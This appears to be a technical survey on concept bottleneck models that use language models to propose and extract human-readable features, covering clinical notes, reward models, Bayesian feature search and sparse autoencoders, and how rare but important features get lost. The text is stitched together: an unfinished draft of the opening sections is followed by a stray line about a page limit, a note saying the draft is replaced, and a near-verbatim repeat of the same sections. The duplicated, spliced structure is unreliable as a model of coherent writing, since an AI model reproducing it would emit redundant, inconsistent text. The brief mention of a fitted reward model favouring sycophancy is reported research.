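# Predicting through human-readable features written by a language model, and the loss of rare but important ones

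## How a language-model feature bottleneck works

A feature bottleneck is a predictive model that works in two stages, so that people can read what each prediction is based on. First, a language model (the *extractor*) reads an input, such as a text, an image or a record, and fills in a short list of named properties, such as whether a hospital note mentions chest pain. Then a much simpler model (the *predictor*) predicts the outcome using only that list. Each named property is a *feature*, and the layer of features is the *bottleneck*, because all information must pass through it to reach the predictor. Most papers call a feature a "concept" and the whole design a concept bottleneck model.

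A feature bottleneck suits clinical notes because doctors rarely trust a prediction they cannot check. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) had a language model answer a radiologist's yes/no questions about chest x-ray reports and gave only the answers to a linear model. In text moderation, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) scored posts against a list of adjectives drawn up with social scientists, and a small classifier used the scores to detect hate speech. The design also suits reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) computed the grade from 13 named features, such as factuality and readability, and *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues,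 2025) used ten.

### Two functions and an invented hospital

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the design as two functions. The extractor g takes an input x and returns a list of feature values, g(x). The predictor f takes that list and returns the prediction, f(g(x)). The model is a bottleneck because the predictor never receives x itself.

The predictor is often a logistic regression. With k features, and φ₁(x) to φₖ(x) standing for their values, it has the form

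P(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each θ is a weight learned from past cases, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. When a feature is present, a positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative weight lowers it.

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 emergency notes, 500 of them about patients who went on to have a bad outcome. The feature "takes five or more medicines" is true of 4,000 notes, and 260 of those patients had a bad outcome. The feature "sudden tearing chest or back pain" is true of only 30 notes, but 18 of those patients had a bad outcome.

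A logistic regression on the tearing-pain feature alone gets θ₀ = −2.98 and a weight of 3.39. The predicted risk is σ(−2.98), about 4.8%, for a note without the feature and σ(0.41), about 60%, for a note with it. The medicines feature, fitted alone, gets a weight of 0.51. These weights mean that tearing pain multiplies the odds of a bad outcome (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) by about 30, and five or more medicines multiply them by about 1.7. In a model with both features, the weights would shift somewhat, depending on how many notes have both.

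| Feature | Notes | Bad outcomes | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes five or more medicines | 4,000 | 260 | 40% | 6.5% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Sudden tearing chest or back pain | 30 | 18 | 0.3% | 60% | 3.6% | 0.52 |

*Prevalence* is the share of inputs in which a feature is present. The next two columns treat each feature as a crude alarm for a bad outcome. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 30 for tearing pain. *Recall* is the share of true cases that are flagged, here 18 of 500. Both measures also apply to the extractor, where a flag is correct if the feature really is in the note. If the extractor flagged 36 notes for tearing pain and 27 of them mentioned it, its precision would be 27 of 36, or 75%, and its recall would be 27 of 30, or 90%.

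*AUC* is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The medicines feature has a higher AUC than tearing pain, although tearing pain is a much worse sign for the patient who has it. This is because AUC averages over all such pairs of patients, and tearing pain is so rare that it can help rank only the pairs that include one of its 30 notes.

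### Hard and soft values

A feature value can be *hard* (yes or no, or one of a few fixed grades) or *soft* (a continuous score). McInerney and colleagues tried both with the same questions. For the hard value, they recorded 1 if "yes" was the language model's most probable next word and 0 otherwise. For the soft value, they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a value of 0.75. Soft values preserve the language model's uncertainty, which the predictor can use. Switching from soft to hard values lowered AUC by between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on the task.

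Soft values are also harder to interpret. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, give the example of a bird without a gray breast. A person asked about the feature would write 0. A soft extractor may return 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a gray head, which gives the predictor information about the species beyond whether the breast is gray. Researchers call this leakage. Koh and colleagues mostly used soft values in their classifiers, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several later papers that found this practice prone to leakage.

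### From hand-labelled x-rays to language models

In 2020, Koh and colleagues pointed to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals from named attributes, and that were replaced by neural networks trained to predict the answer directly from pixels. They showed that a modern network could work the same way as the earlier systems. One of their tasks was to grade the severity of knee arthritis, using 36,369 data points and ten findings that radiologists had already graded, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. They turned an ordinary network into a bottleneck by resizing one layer to have one unit per feature and training each unit to match its human label.

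People had therefore chosen every feature and supplied the labels, which Koh and colleagues name as the drawback of the method. The bird attribute labels were still so noisy that the team settled them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, the team labeled all crows that way.

Within a few years, language models took over both proposing the features and measuring them. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write descriptions of each class of image, cut them into short phrases, and used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture, to score every image on every phrase. Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, used ChatGPT instead of domain experts to list the features for a text. Ludan, Lyu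 and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, prompted a language model both to propose the features and to measure them. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* uses a model's written description of an image as the bottleneck, followed by a light extraction and classification step.

A language-model feature bottleneck saves labour, but I think it matters more to anyone building one that it changes what can count as a feature.

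The page limit does not apply here.

The text above is an unfinished draft that broke off. The complete section follows and replaces it.

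## How a language-model feature bottleneck works

A feature bottleneck is a predictive model that works in two stages, so that people can read what each prediction is based on. In the first stage, a language model called the *extractor* reads an input (a text, an image, a record) and fills in the values of a short list of named properties, or *features*, such as whether a hospital note mentions chest pain. In the second stage, a much simpler model called the *predictor* uses only those values to predict the outcome. The layer of features is the *bottleneck*, because all information has to pass through it to reach the predictor. Most papers call a feature a "concept" and the whole design a "concept bottleneck model".

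The design suits clinical notes because doctors are wary of predictions they cannot check. In *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), a language model answers a radiologist's yes/no questions about chest x-ray reports, and a linear model receives only the answers. For text moderation, *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) scores posts against a list of adjectives drawn up with social scientists and uses a small classifier to detect hate speech from those scores. The design also suits reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) computes the grade from 13 named features, such as factuality and readability, and *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues,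 2025) computes it from ten.

### Two functions and an invented hospital

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote the design as two functions in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The extractor g takes an input x and returns a list of feature values, g(x). The predictor f takes that list and returns the prediction, f(g(x)). The model is a bottleneck because f never receives x itself.

The predictor is often a logistic regression. With k features, and φ₁(x) to φₖ(x) standing for their values, it has the form

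P(y = 1 | x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θₖφₖ(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The fitting procedure estimates each weight θ from past cases, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive weight raises the predicted risk when the feature is present, and a negative weight lowers it.

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 emergency notes, 500 of them about patients who later had a bad outcome. The feature "takes five or more medicines" is true of 4,000 notes, and 260 of those patients had a bad outcome. The feature "sudden tearing chest or back pain" is true of only 30 notes, but 18 of those patients had a bad outcome.

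A logistic regression on the tearing-pain feature alone gives θ₀ = −2.98 and a weight of 3.39. The predicted risk is therefore σ(−2.98), about 4.8%, for a note without the feature and σ(0.41), about 60%, for a note with it. A regression on the medicines feature alone gives a weight of 0.51. These weights mean that tearing pain multiplies the odds of a bad outcome (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) by about 30, and five or more medicines multiply them by about 1.7. The weights would shift somewhat in a model with both features, depending on how many notes have both.

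| Feature | Notes | Bad outcomes | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes five or more medicines | 4,000 | 260 | 40% | 6.5% | 52% | 0.56 |
| Sudden tearing chest or back pain | 30 | 18 | 0.3% | 60% | 3.6% | 0.52 |

*Prevalence* is the share of inputs in which a feature is truly present. The precision and recall columns treat each feature as a crude alarm for a bad outcome. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly, which is 18 of 30 for tearing pain. *Recall* is the share of true items that are flagged, which is 18 of 500. Both measures also apply to the extractor, where a flag is correct if the feature really is in the note. If the extractor flagged 36 notes for tearing pain and 27 of them mentioned it, its precision would be 75%, and its recall would be 90%, or 27 of the 30 notes that mention it.

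*AUC* is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The medicines feature has a higher AUC than tearing pain, although tearing pain is by far the worse sign for a patient who has it. This is because AUC averages over all pairs of patients, and the rare feature can help rank only the pairs that include one of its 30 notes.

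### Hard and soft values

A feature value can be *hard* (yes or no, or one of a few fixed grades) or *soft* (a continuous score). McInerney and colleagues tried both with the same questions. The hard value was 1 if "yes" was the language model's most probable next word, and 0 otherwise. The soft value was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For example, if "yes" had probability 0.6 and "no" had 0.2, the soft value was 0.75. Soft values preserve information about how uncertain the language model was, which the predictor can use. Switching from soft to hard values lowered AUC by between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on the task.

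Soft values are also harder to interpret. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird without a gray breast. A person would label the feature 0, but a soft extractor may return 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a gray head. The predictor then receives information about the species that the words "gray breast" don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Koh and colleagues fed soft values to most of their classifiers, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three later papers on how prone this practice is to leakage.

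### From hand-labelled x-rays to language models

The idea predates 2020. Koh and colleagues point to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals from named attributes. Neural networks trained to go straight from pixels to answer later displaced them. Koh and colleagues introduced a simple way to give a modern network the same structure, by resizing one layer to have one unit per feature and training each unit to match a human label. They tested it on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays, using ten findings that radiologists had already graded, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The second was to identify which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour.

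People chose every feature and supplied the labels, which Koh and colleagues name as the drawback of the method. The labels for the bird attributes were still noisy, so the team set them by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, the team gave all crows that label.

Within a few years, language models took over both proposing the features and measuring them. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to describe each class of image and CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture, to score every image on every phrase. In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) used ChatGPT instead of domain experts to list the features. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*,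 Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model both to propose the features and to measure them. In *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models*, the bottleneck is a model's written description of an image, followed by a light extraction and classification step.

This saves labour and also widens the choice of features. Koh's team could use only what somebody had labelled, but now a feature can be any question that fits in a sentence, and there is no limit to how many can be written. Feng and colleagues observe that "smoking status" alone can be narrowed to whether the patient has quit, or broadened to substance use.

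Nobody knows how good the labels are until a person checks them. The same paper warns of hallucinated and inconsistent answers, and *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) criticizes earlier methods for training on such labels without allowing for their uncertainty. McInerney's team had no reference answers for the chest x-ray questions until their radiologist labelled 50 reports by hand.

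### Explanations built in, and explanations added later

The usual alternative is to train an opaque model first and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Koh and colleagues tested one version on the knee x-rays by training an ordinary network without features, then fitting a linear probe, a small model that predicts the radiologists' findings from the network's internal activity. The probe's average error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck. Even an accurate probe would not have shown that the network used the findings, because a finding can be recoverable from a network that doesn't use it. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, make the same objection to post-hoc methods in general.

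In a bottleneck, the prediction is made only from the features, so there is no such gap. This guarantee covers only the predictor. Why the extractor answered "yes" to tearing pain is as hard to explain as any other language-model output, and Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues say that their method does not make the language model transparent. A user can at least compare the answer with the note.

### Reading, correcting and removing

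Ludan and colleagues show how to read a prediction, using restaurant reviews. Each feature takes the value +1 (positive), −1 (negative) or 0 (unclear or not mentioned). The weights are the same for all reviews. Food quality and whether the customer recommends the restaurant have among the largest weights, and menu variety has a much smaller one. For one review, the extractor gave +1 to recommendation and menu variety and −1 to atmosphere and value for money, and the weighted sum came to three stars. The supporting passage appears beside each value, such as "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed" for menu variety.

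If a value is wrong, the user can overwrite it and the predictor recalculates. If the extractor at the invented hospital misses a tearing pain, a doctor can change the 0 to a 1, which raises the risk in the one-feature model from 4.8% to 60%. Koh and colleagues measured the benefit of such corrections on the knee x-rays. Supplying the true values of two of the ten findings cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections were simulated using the dataset's own labels. The benefit also depended on the features matching their names. In a version trained mostly to get the final grade right, at the expense of the features, supplying the true values slightly increased the error.

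In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report two studies with 705 participants in total. One group classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and another distinguished between two species of sparrow. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's prediction, some also saw its six features, and some could change the features as well. The model was right on eight of every ten items.

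In the sparrow study, accuracy was 73% without help, 79% with the model's prediction alone and 83% with features that people could change, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. About a third of the people who could change features never did. Excluding them raises the 83% to 86%, which is barely significantly different from 79% (p = 0.049), but the people who remain may have been more motivated. In the email study, where features such as "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, corrections did not improve accuracy. In both studies, people changed wrong values far more often than right ones, but they changed only 22% of the wrong values in the emails and 33% in the sparrows. Koh's simulated gains therefore seem to be an upper limit on what a casual user will get.

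The evidence from practice is more encouraging for removing features, which takes one expert and helps every later case. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a model with five yes/no features to predict which children with a head injury would turn out to have a traumatic brain injury. The first version reached an AUC of 0.92, but the clinical team objected to two of its features. One was "brain bleed", with a weight of 1.74, which doctors normally learn about only from the scan that the model was meant to help them decide on. Many of the children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed. The other feature recorded whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness, which reflects how staff write notes more than how the child is doing. The team removed the patients with earlier scan results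 and reworded the instructions so that features had to describe the patient. The final AUC was 0.90, which they considered more realistic. Deleting only the question about bleeding would probably not have been enough, since other phrases in those notes could have revealed the diagnosis.

A user can also keep a feature and change its weight. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and fitted a reward model as a weighted sum of the scores. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user had stated. The researchers replaced that reward with a penalty, and the chatbots they trained with it were much less swayed by users' opinions, including on topics absent from the training data. However, the fitted model included only 89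 of the 329 criteria. Many of the others describe behaviour that rarely or never came up in the experiments, so there was too little data to estimate their weights.

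## Proposing candidate features

Gaebler's team could take its 329 criteria from a published document. Most prediction tasks have no such document, so an expert or a language model has to write the *candidate features*, which are features proposed for the bottleneck but not yet in it. This step limits the later ones, which can only choose among the candidates.

### Questions written by experts

The radiologist who wrote the questions for McInerney and colleagues listed 105 features that would help sort chest x-ray reports into categories such as pneumonia, fracture and enlarged heart. Some are broad, such as whether the patient is normal. Others are signs few people outside radiology know, such as Kerley B lines or a bat wing opacity.

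An expert can list a sign because of what it means for the patient, even if few records contain it. But experts forget things. While labelling reports by hand, the radiologist noticed many missing features that would probably have improved the predictions. The team also deleted features at random from the finished model. The way accuracy fell suggested that adding more features would have raised it further.

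For three other tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, the team used a cruder rule and turned each of the ten most common diagnosis codes in the training data into a question. They report that adding more codes did not noticeably raise AUC. This is weak evidence against including rare diagnoses, because such diagnoses have little effect on AUC. The team also wrote two questions of their own, on whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. These improved the predictions by amounts that varied between tasks.

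Some candidate questions only restate the prediction task. If the task is to predict death in hospital, the answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" will correlate strongly with the outcome, but the reader still has to find out what in the record raised the risk. McInerney and colleagues therefore warn against such *label paraphrases* and recommend features that a doctor can verify in the record, such as an enlarged heart.

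### A language model's general knowledge

In 2022, Yang and colleagues replaced the expert with GPT-3 in a method called LaBo. They collected 500 sentences for each class of image using five prompt templates, one of which asks what the class looks like. A smaller model cut the sentences into short phrases, and a text search removed the class names.

This gives far too many candidates, so LaBo chooses a subset C for each class by maximising a score:

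F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(c′, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen phrases c. D(c) is high if a phrase matches the images of only a few classes, so this term favours phrases that tell classes apart. The second sum runs over all the candidates c′, and φ measures how similar each one is to the closest chosen phrase, so this term favours a varied selection. The constants α and β weight the two terms. By default LaBo keeps 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for 200 bird species, so its bottleneck is still large, though smaller than the pool of candidates.

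General knowledge helped most when there was little data. Yang and colleagues compared LaBo with a linear classifier that used CLIP's image representation directly. With one training image per class, LaBo's mean accuracy over 11 datasets was 63.4%, against 51.7% for the classifier. With all the training images, LaBo was slightly less accurate, at 85.7% against 87.4%.

The method fails when GPT-3 describes the wrong thing or gives facts that nobody can check in a photograph. A simple prompt about the flower called bird of paradise produced descriptions of birds. For water lilies, one of the top features was that they appear in artworks.

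### Features suggested by mistakes

LaBo's prompts contain no training examples. In 2023, Ludan and colleagues introduced Text Bottleneck Models, which use the predictor's errors to guide the proposals. The program starts with an empty list of features. In each round, it looks for training texts that have similar feature values but that the current model predicts badly. For example, if the list contains only atmosphere and food quality, a three-star review that praises both but complains of a limited menu has the same values as a five-star review that praises everything. The program gives GPT-4 such examples and the existing list, and GPT-4 proposes a feature that could separate the examples, such as menu variety.

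Another prompt fixes ambiguous questions. The program then retrains the predictor with the candidate feature and keeps the feature only if the predictor's score on 100 randomly chosen training texts improves by more than a set margin. Ludan's team ran 30 rounds, usually with 250 training texts.

Three of the researchers then judged the accepted features on six datasets. Only 1% were irrelevant to the task, but 15% paraphrased the label and 25% repeated other features, even though GPT-4 could see the existing list each time. A few features also exposed faults in the data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the model had accepted features that depended on only one of the two sentences, which is a known shortcut in that dataset.

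Feng and colleagues point out two limits of learning from mistakes. A prompt has room for only a few misclassified examples, and the program cannot revise a feature it accepted in an earlier round.

### Bayesian search

Feng and colleagues designed BC-LLM (2024) to avoid both limits. The model has a fixed number of features, K, often about five. The algorithm goes through the list several times, dropping each feature in turn and looking for a better one.

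Before the search starts, a language model reads every input and writes short keyphrases, such as "diabetes", along with synonyms and more general terms. A regression finds the keyphrases that best predict the outcome, and the language model uses them to write K starting features. Each update then has four steps:

1. Drop feature k and draw a random half of the data, called S. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the keyphrases and the remaining K − 1 features. The keyphrases with the largest weights show what the remaining features are missing.
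2. Give those keyphrases to the language model, which proposes ten candidates and a probability for each. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", for example, it might propose a history of kidney disease.
3. Have the extractor answer all ten questions for each input, in a single query per input.
4. Accept a candidate or restore the old feature, depending on how well each predicts the outcomes in the other half of the data, called Sᶜ.

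For a single candidate č that would replace the feature cₖ, the probability of acceptance is

α = min{ p(y_Sᶜ | y_S, c₋ₖ, č, X) / p(y_Sᶜ | y_S, c₋ₖ, cₖ, X), 1 }

Here X stands for the inputs, y_S and y_Sᶜ for the outcomes in the two halves, and c₋ₖ for the features that stay. The top of the fraction is the probability of the held-out outcomes under a model that includes the candidate and has learned its weights from S. The bottom is the same probability with the old feature. The algorithm always accepts a candidate that makes the held-out outcomes twice as probable, and accepts one that makes them half as probable half the time. Accepting some worse features lets the search move away from a list that no single replacement would improve.

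The rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to compute directly. The general form of the ratio is

[p(c₋ₖ, č | y, X) · Q(cₖ)] / [p(c₋ₖ, cₖ | y, X) · Q(č)]

where Q is the probability that the language model proposes a given feature. For any feature c, p(c₋ₖ, c | y, X) is proportional to p(y_Sᶜ | y_S, c₋ₖ, c, X) · p(c | c₋ₖ, y_S, X). Suppose that the language model, having seen only the outcomes in S, proposes each feature with exactly the probability p(c | c₋ₖ, y_S, X). That factor then cancels with Q, leaving the ratio of held-out probabilities.

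The derivation also shows why the language model is given only half the outcomes. If it were given all of them, the ratio would always cancel to 1, and the algorithm would accept every proposal, however bad. If it were given none, the test would still work, but most proposals would be irrelevant and the search would be slow. With ten candidates at once, the algorithm first picks one at random, favouring those with a high held-out probability and a high probability from the language model. It then applies a version of the same test that accounts for the other nine.

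Real language models do not propose features with exactly the right probabilities, so Feng and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that does not require exact probabilities. Under this theorem, the share of time the search spends on the best list of features tends to 1 as the number of inputs grows. The best list is the one with the highest expected log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the true outcomes.

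The proof still assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, that a single list is better than every other by a fixed margin, and that the features in a list are not redundant. It also assumes that the number of features the language model could ever propose is at most exp(n^(1−ε)) for some ε between 0 and 1, where n is the number of inputs.

The proof's most important assumption is that, whenever the list is incomplete, some missing feature from the best list would be the best possible addition, and the language model proposes it with at least some fixed probability η. The proof therefore assumes that the language model will eventually propose the right feature, and guarantees that the search will then identify it.

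Feng's team ran only five passes through the list, and in the first pass the algorithm always took the best candidate. The final prediction is an average over the feature lists from the later updates. Averaging makes the result somewhat harder to read than one fixed list, but the share of lists that include a feature shows how certain that feature is. In a model of hospital readmission, for instance, a history of drug use was in 76% of the lists and substance dependence in 6%.

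The team tested BC-LLM on three kinds of data. For the bird photographs, they split the 200 species into 37 families and had BC-LLM tell apart the species within each. They did not tell the language model that the labels were species. BC-LLM's mean accuracy was 68.0%, against 65.8% for a bottleneck built on 312 human-labelled attributes and 66.4% for an ordinary neural network. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so it is safest to say that BC-LLM matched both. A method that learns from mistakes, as Text Bottleneck Models do, reached only 53.8%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of GPT-4o-mini, the gap was much smaller, with BC-LLM at 66.5% and learning from mistakes at 64.0%.

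The next test used real hospital notes but simulated the outcomes from five features, such as smoking and unemployment, so that the team knew the right answer. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a model given the five true features, and it recovered more of them than the other methods. When two versions of a feature were almost impossible to distinguish, such as different wordings of the smoking question, BC-LLM spread its probability over both.

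The last test was the most realistic. A hospital already had a model that predicted readmission of heart failure patients from laboratory results and other tabular data, with an AUC of 0.60. Adding four features from the notes raised the AUC to 0.64. With only 500 test patients, the 95% interval for the new AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the features made sense. Four clinicians rated about 25 features for relevance to readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's features averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1. After learning which method had produced each feature, the clinicians remarked that substance dependence is often in the notes but rarely in the tables, and that some features pointed to things the hospital could change, such as ensuring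 follow-up appointments were scheduled. The ratings measure relevance, so they don't show whether an important feature was missing.

### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach finds patterns in the data first and names them afterwards. It starts from an *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that converts the embedding x into another list z, usually much longer, and then tries to reconstruct x from z. In training, it minimises

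‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of those values to zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values. Either way, the network has to describe each text with a few active units out of thousands, and in practice many units come to respond to one recognisable property.

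Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this into a method for proposing features, HypotheSAEs. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of a set of texts and select the units that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate each selected unit with texts that do not activate it, and describes the difference. Applied to news headlines and their clicks, the method can produce a feature such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". On synthetic data with known answers, the paper reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at least 0.06 higher than those of earlier methods.

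The description may not fit the unit. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a check in which a language model labels a sample of texts for the named property, and researchers compare the labels with the unit's values. Some units are very specific. The paper's examples from congressional speeches include units that capture the national debt, North Dakota, and people named Katie or Kathryn.

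Sparse autoencoders have had a mixed reception. In a study of 113 classification tasks that Peng and colleagues discuss, classifiers built on the autoencoders' units did no better than classifiers built on the language model's original representation. Peng and colleagues argue that such results concern properties researchers had already named, and that sparse autoencoders are strong at finding properties nobody had thought to look for. For a feature bottleneck, this suggests using the autoencoder to propose a feature and a language model to measure it.

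More recent work tries to make the candidates more stable. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses sparse coding, a related technique, to get more consistent results. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an autoencoder already trained on an outside collection of texts. This could help with rare features, since a property that is rare in one hospital's notes may be common in a larger collection.

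### Comparing inputs in pairs

Language models can now read hundreds of texts in one prompt, so the simplest method is to show them the data and ask for features. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) tested this method on 200 job application letters generated with known properties, 16 of which a good method should find. GPT-5.4, reading all 200 letters with high reasoning effort, found 13. Scoring the letters several times and averaging the results did not recover the other three, so the failure was in proposing features rather than measuring them.

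They instead show a language model two letters at a time. The model describes in its own words how the letters differ and which is stronger on each point. Another call groups these reasons into a shared list of features. For each pair and feature, the value is +1 if the model rated the letter shown first as stronger, −1 if it rated the other as stronger, and 0 if it did not mention the feature.

A statistical model then estimates a score for every letter on every feature. If Δ is the difference between two letters' scores on feature k, and σ is the same function as in logistic regression, then

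P(the language model mentions k) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γₖ)

P(it favours the letter shown first, given that it mentions k) = σ(Δ + β)

The function log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference, whichever letter is ahead. The constant γₖ captures how readily the language model mentions the feature, and β captures any preference for the letter it sees first. If γₖ is −3 and β is 0.2, the language model mentions the feature for 9% of pairs with equal scores and 27% of pairs with a difference of 2. If the first letter leads by 2 and the language model mentions the feature, it favours that letter 90% of the time. Small differences often go unmentioned, so the model also learns from the zeros.

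Finally, a filter removes features with unreliable scores, such as those where most of the variation between letters could be noise. The method found all 16 properties and cost $3.45, compared with $0.26 for a single prompt. Splitting the letters among several language models and merging their lists found only 12, so the benefit did not come just from using more models. The test provides little evidence about rare features, because even the four properties that the team called "niche" appeared in half the letters on average.

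Arnaudo and colleagues also applied the method to a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The method proposed 29 features of persuasive replies, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone, and the filter kept 16. In 62.1% of cases, a simple predictor using those 16 identified which of two replies had persuaded the original poster. Sixteen features that GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing any data did almost as well, at 61.3%, but they overlapped much more. They carried about as much distinct information as four unrelated features, compared with about six to eight for the 16 from the data.

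### How rare features go missing

Suppose the invented hospital gives a language model a random sample of 100 notes and asks it for features that predict a bad outcome. Only 30 of the 10,000 notes mention sudden tearing chest or back pain, so the chance that at least one note in the sample mentions it is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 1,000 notes.

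The hospital could instead choose 50 notes from patients with bad outcomes and 50 from patients with good ones. Tearing pain appears in 18 of the 500 bad-outcome notes (3.6%) and in 12 of the other 9,500 (0.13%). The chance that at least one sampled note mentions it is now 1 − 0.964⁵⁰ × 0.9987⁵⁰, or about 0.85.

This works only because tearing pain is much more common among patients with bad outcomes. A severe drug allergy might also appear in 30 notes. Doctors need to know about it because it changes which drug they give, but if staff always catch it in time, these patients do no worse than anyone else. The allergy is then equally common in both groups, and the balanced sample has the same 0.26 chance of including it. For a rare feature found only in patients who did well, the chance falls from 0.26 to 0.15, because the balanced sample has 50 good outcomes instead of about 95.

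Even when the sample includes the feature, the language model still has to notice it. On average, fewer than two notes in the balanced sample mention tearing pain. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) show how easily differences within a small group are missed. They built two collections of US bill summaries with known differences between them, then made social-policy bills scarcer in one. The task was to find the differences within social policy. A language model scored each answer from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same as the true difference).

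| Method | Equal shares | Social-policy bills scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model with sampled bills | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ordinary selection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sparse autoencoder, selection adjusted for group size | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The adjusted method compares bills within each topic and gives small groups more weight. A researcher has to specify the groups in advance, so the method would help with tearing pain only if someone had already thought to examine, say, patients with chest pain separately. The scarce bills were also far less rare than tearing pain. At the hardest setting, Xu and colleagues included social-policy topics at a rate of 0.2 and the other topics at 0.8.

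The search methods can lose rare features too. If the hospital used Text Bottleneck Models and scored each candidate on 100 random notes, there would be a 74% chance that none of the notes mentioned tearing pain. That feature would then be 0 for every note and could not separate them, so the program would almost certainly reject it. LaBo scores a phrase by its average match with all the images in a class, so fitting one image in a hundred hardly raises the average. In the pairwise method, the language model is likely to mention tearing pain only when exactly one of the two notes has it, which happens in about six of every 1,000 random pairs.

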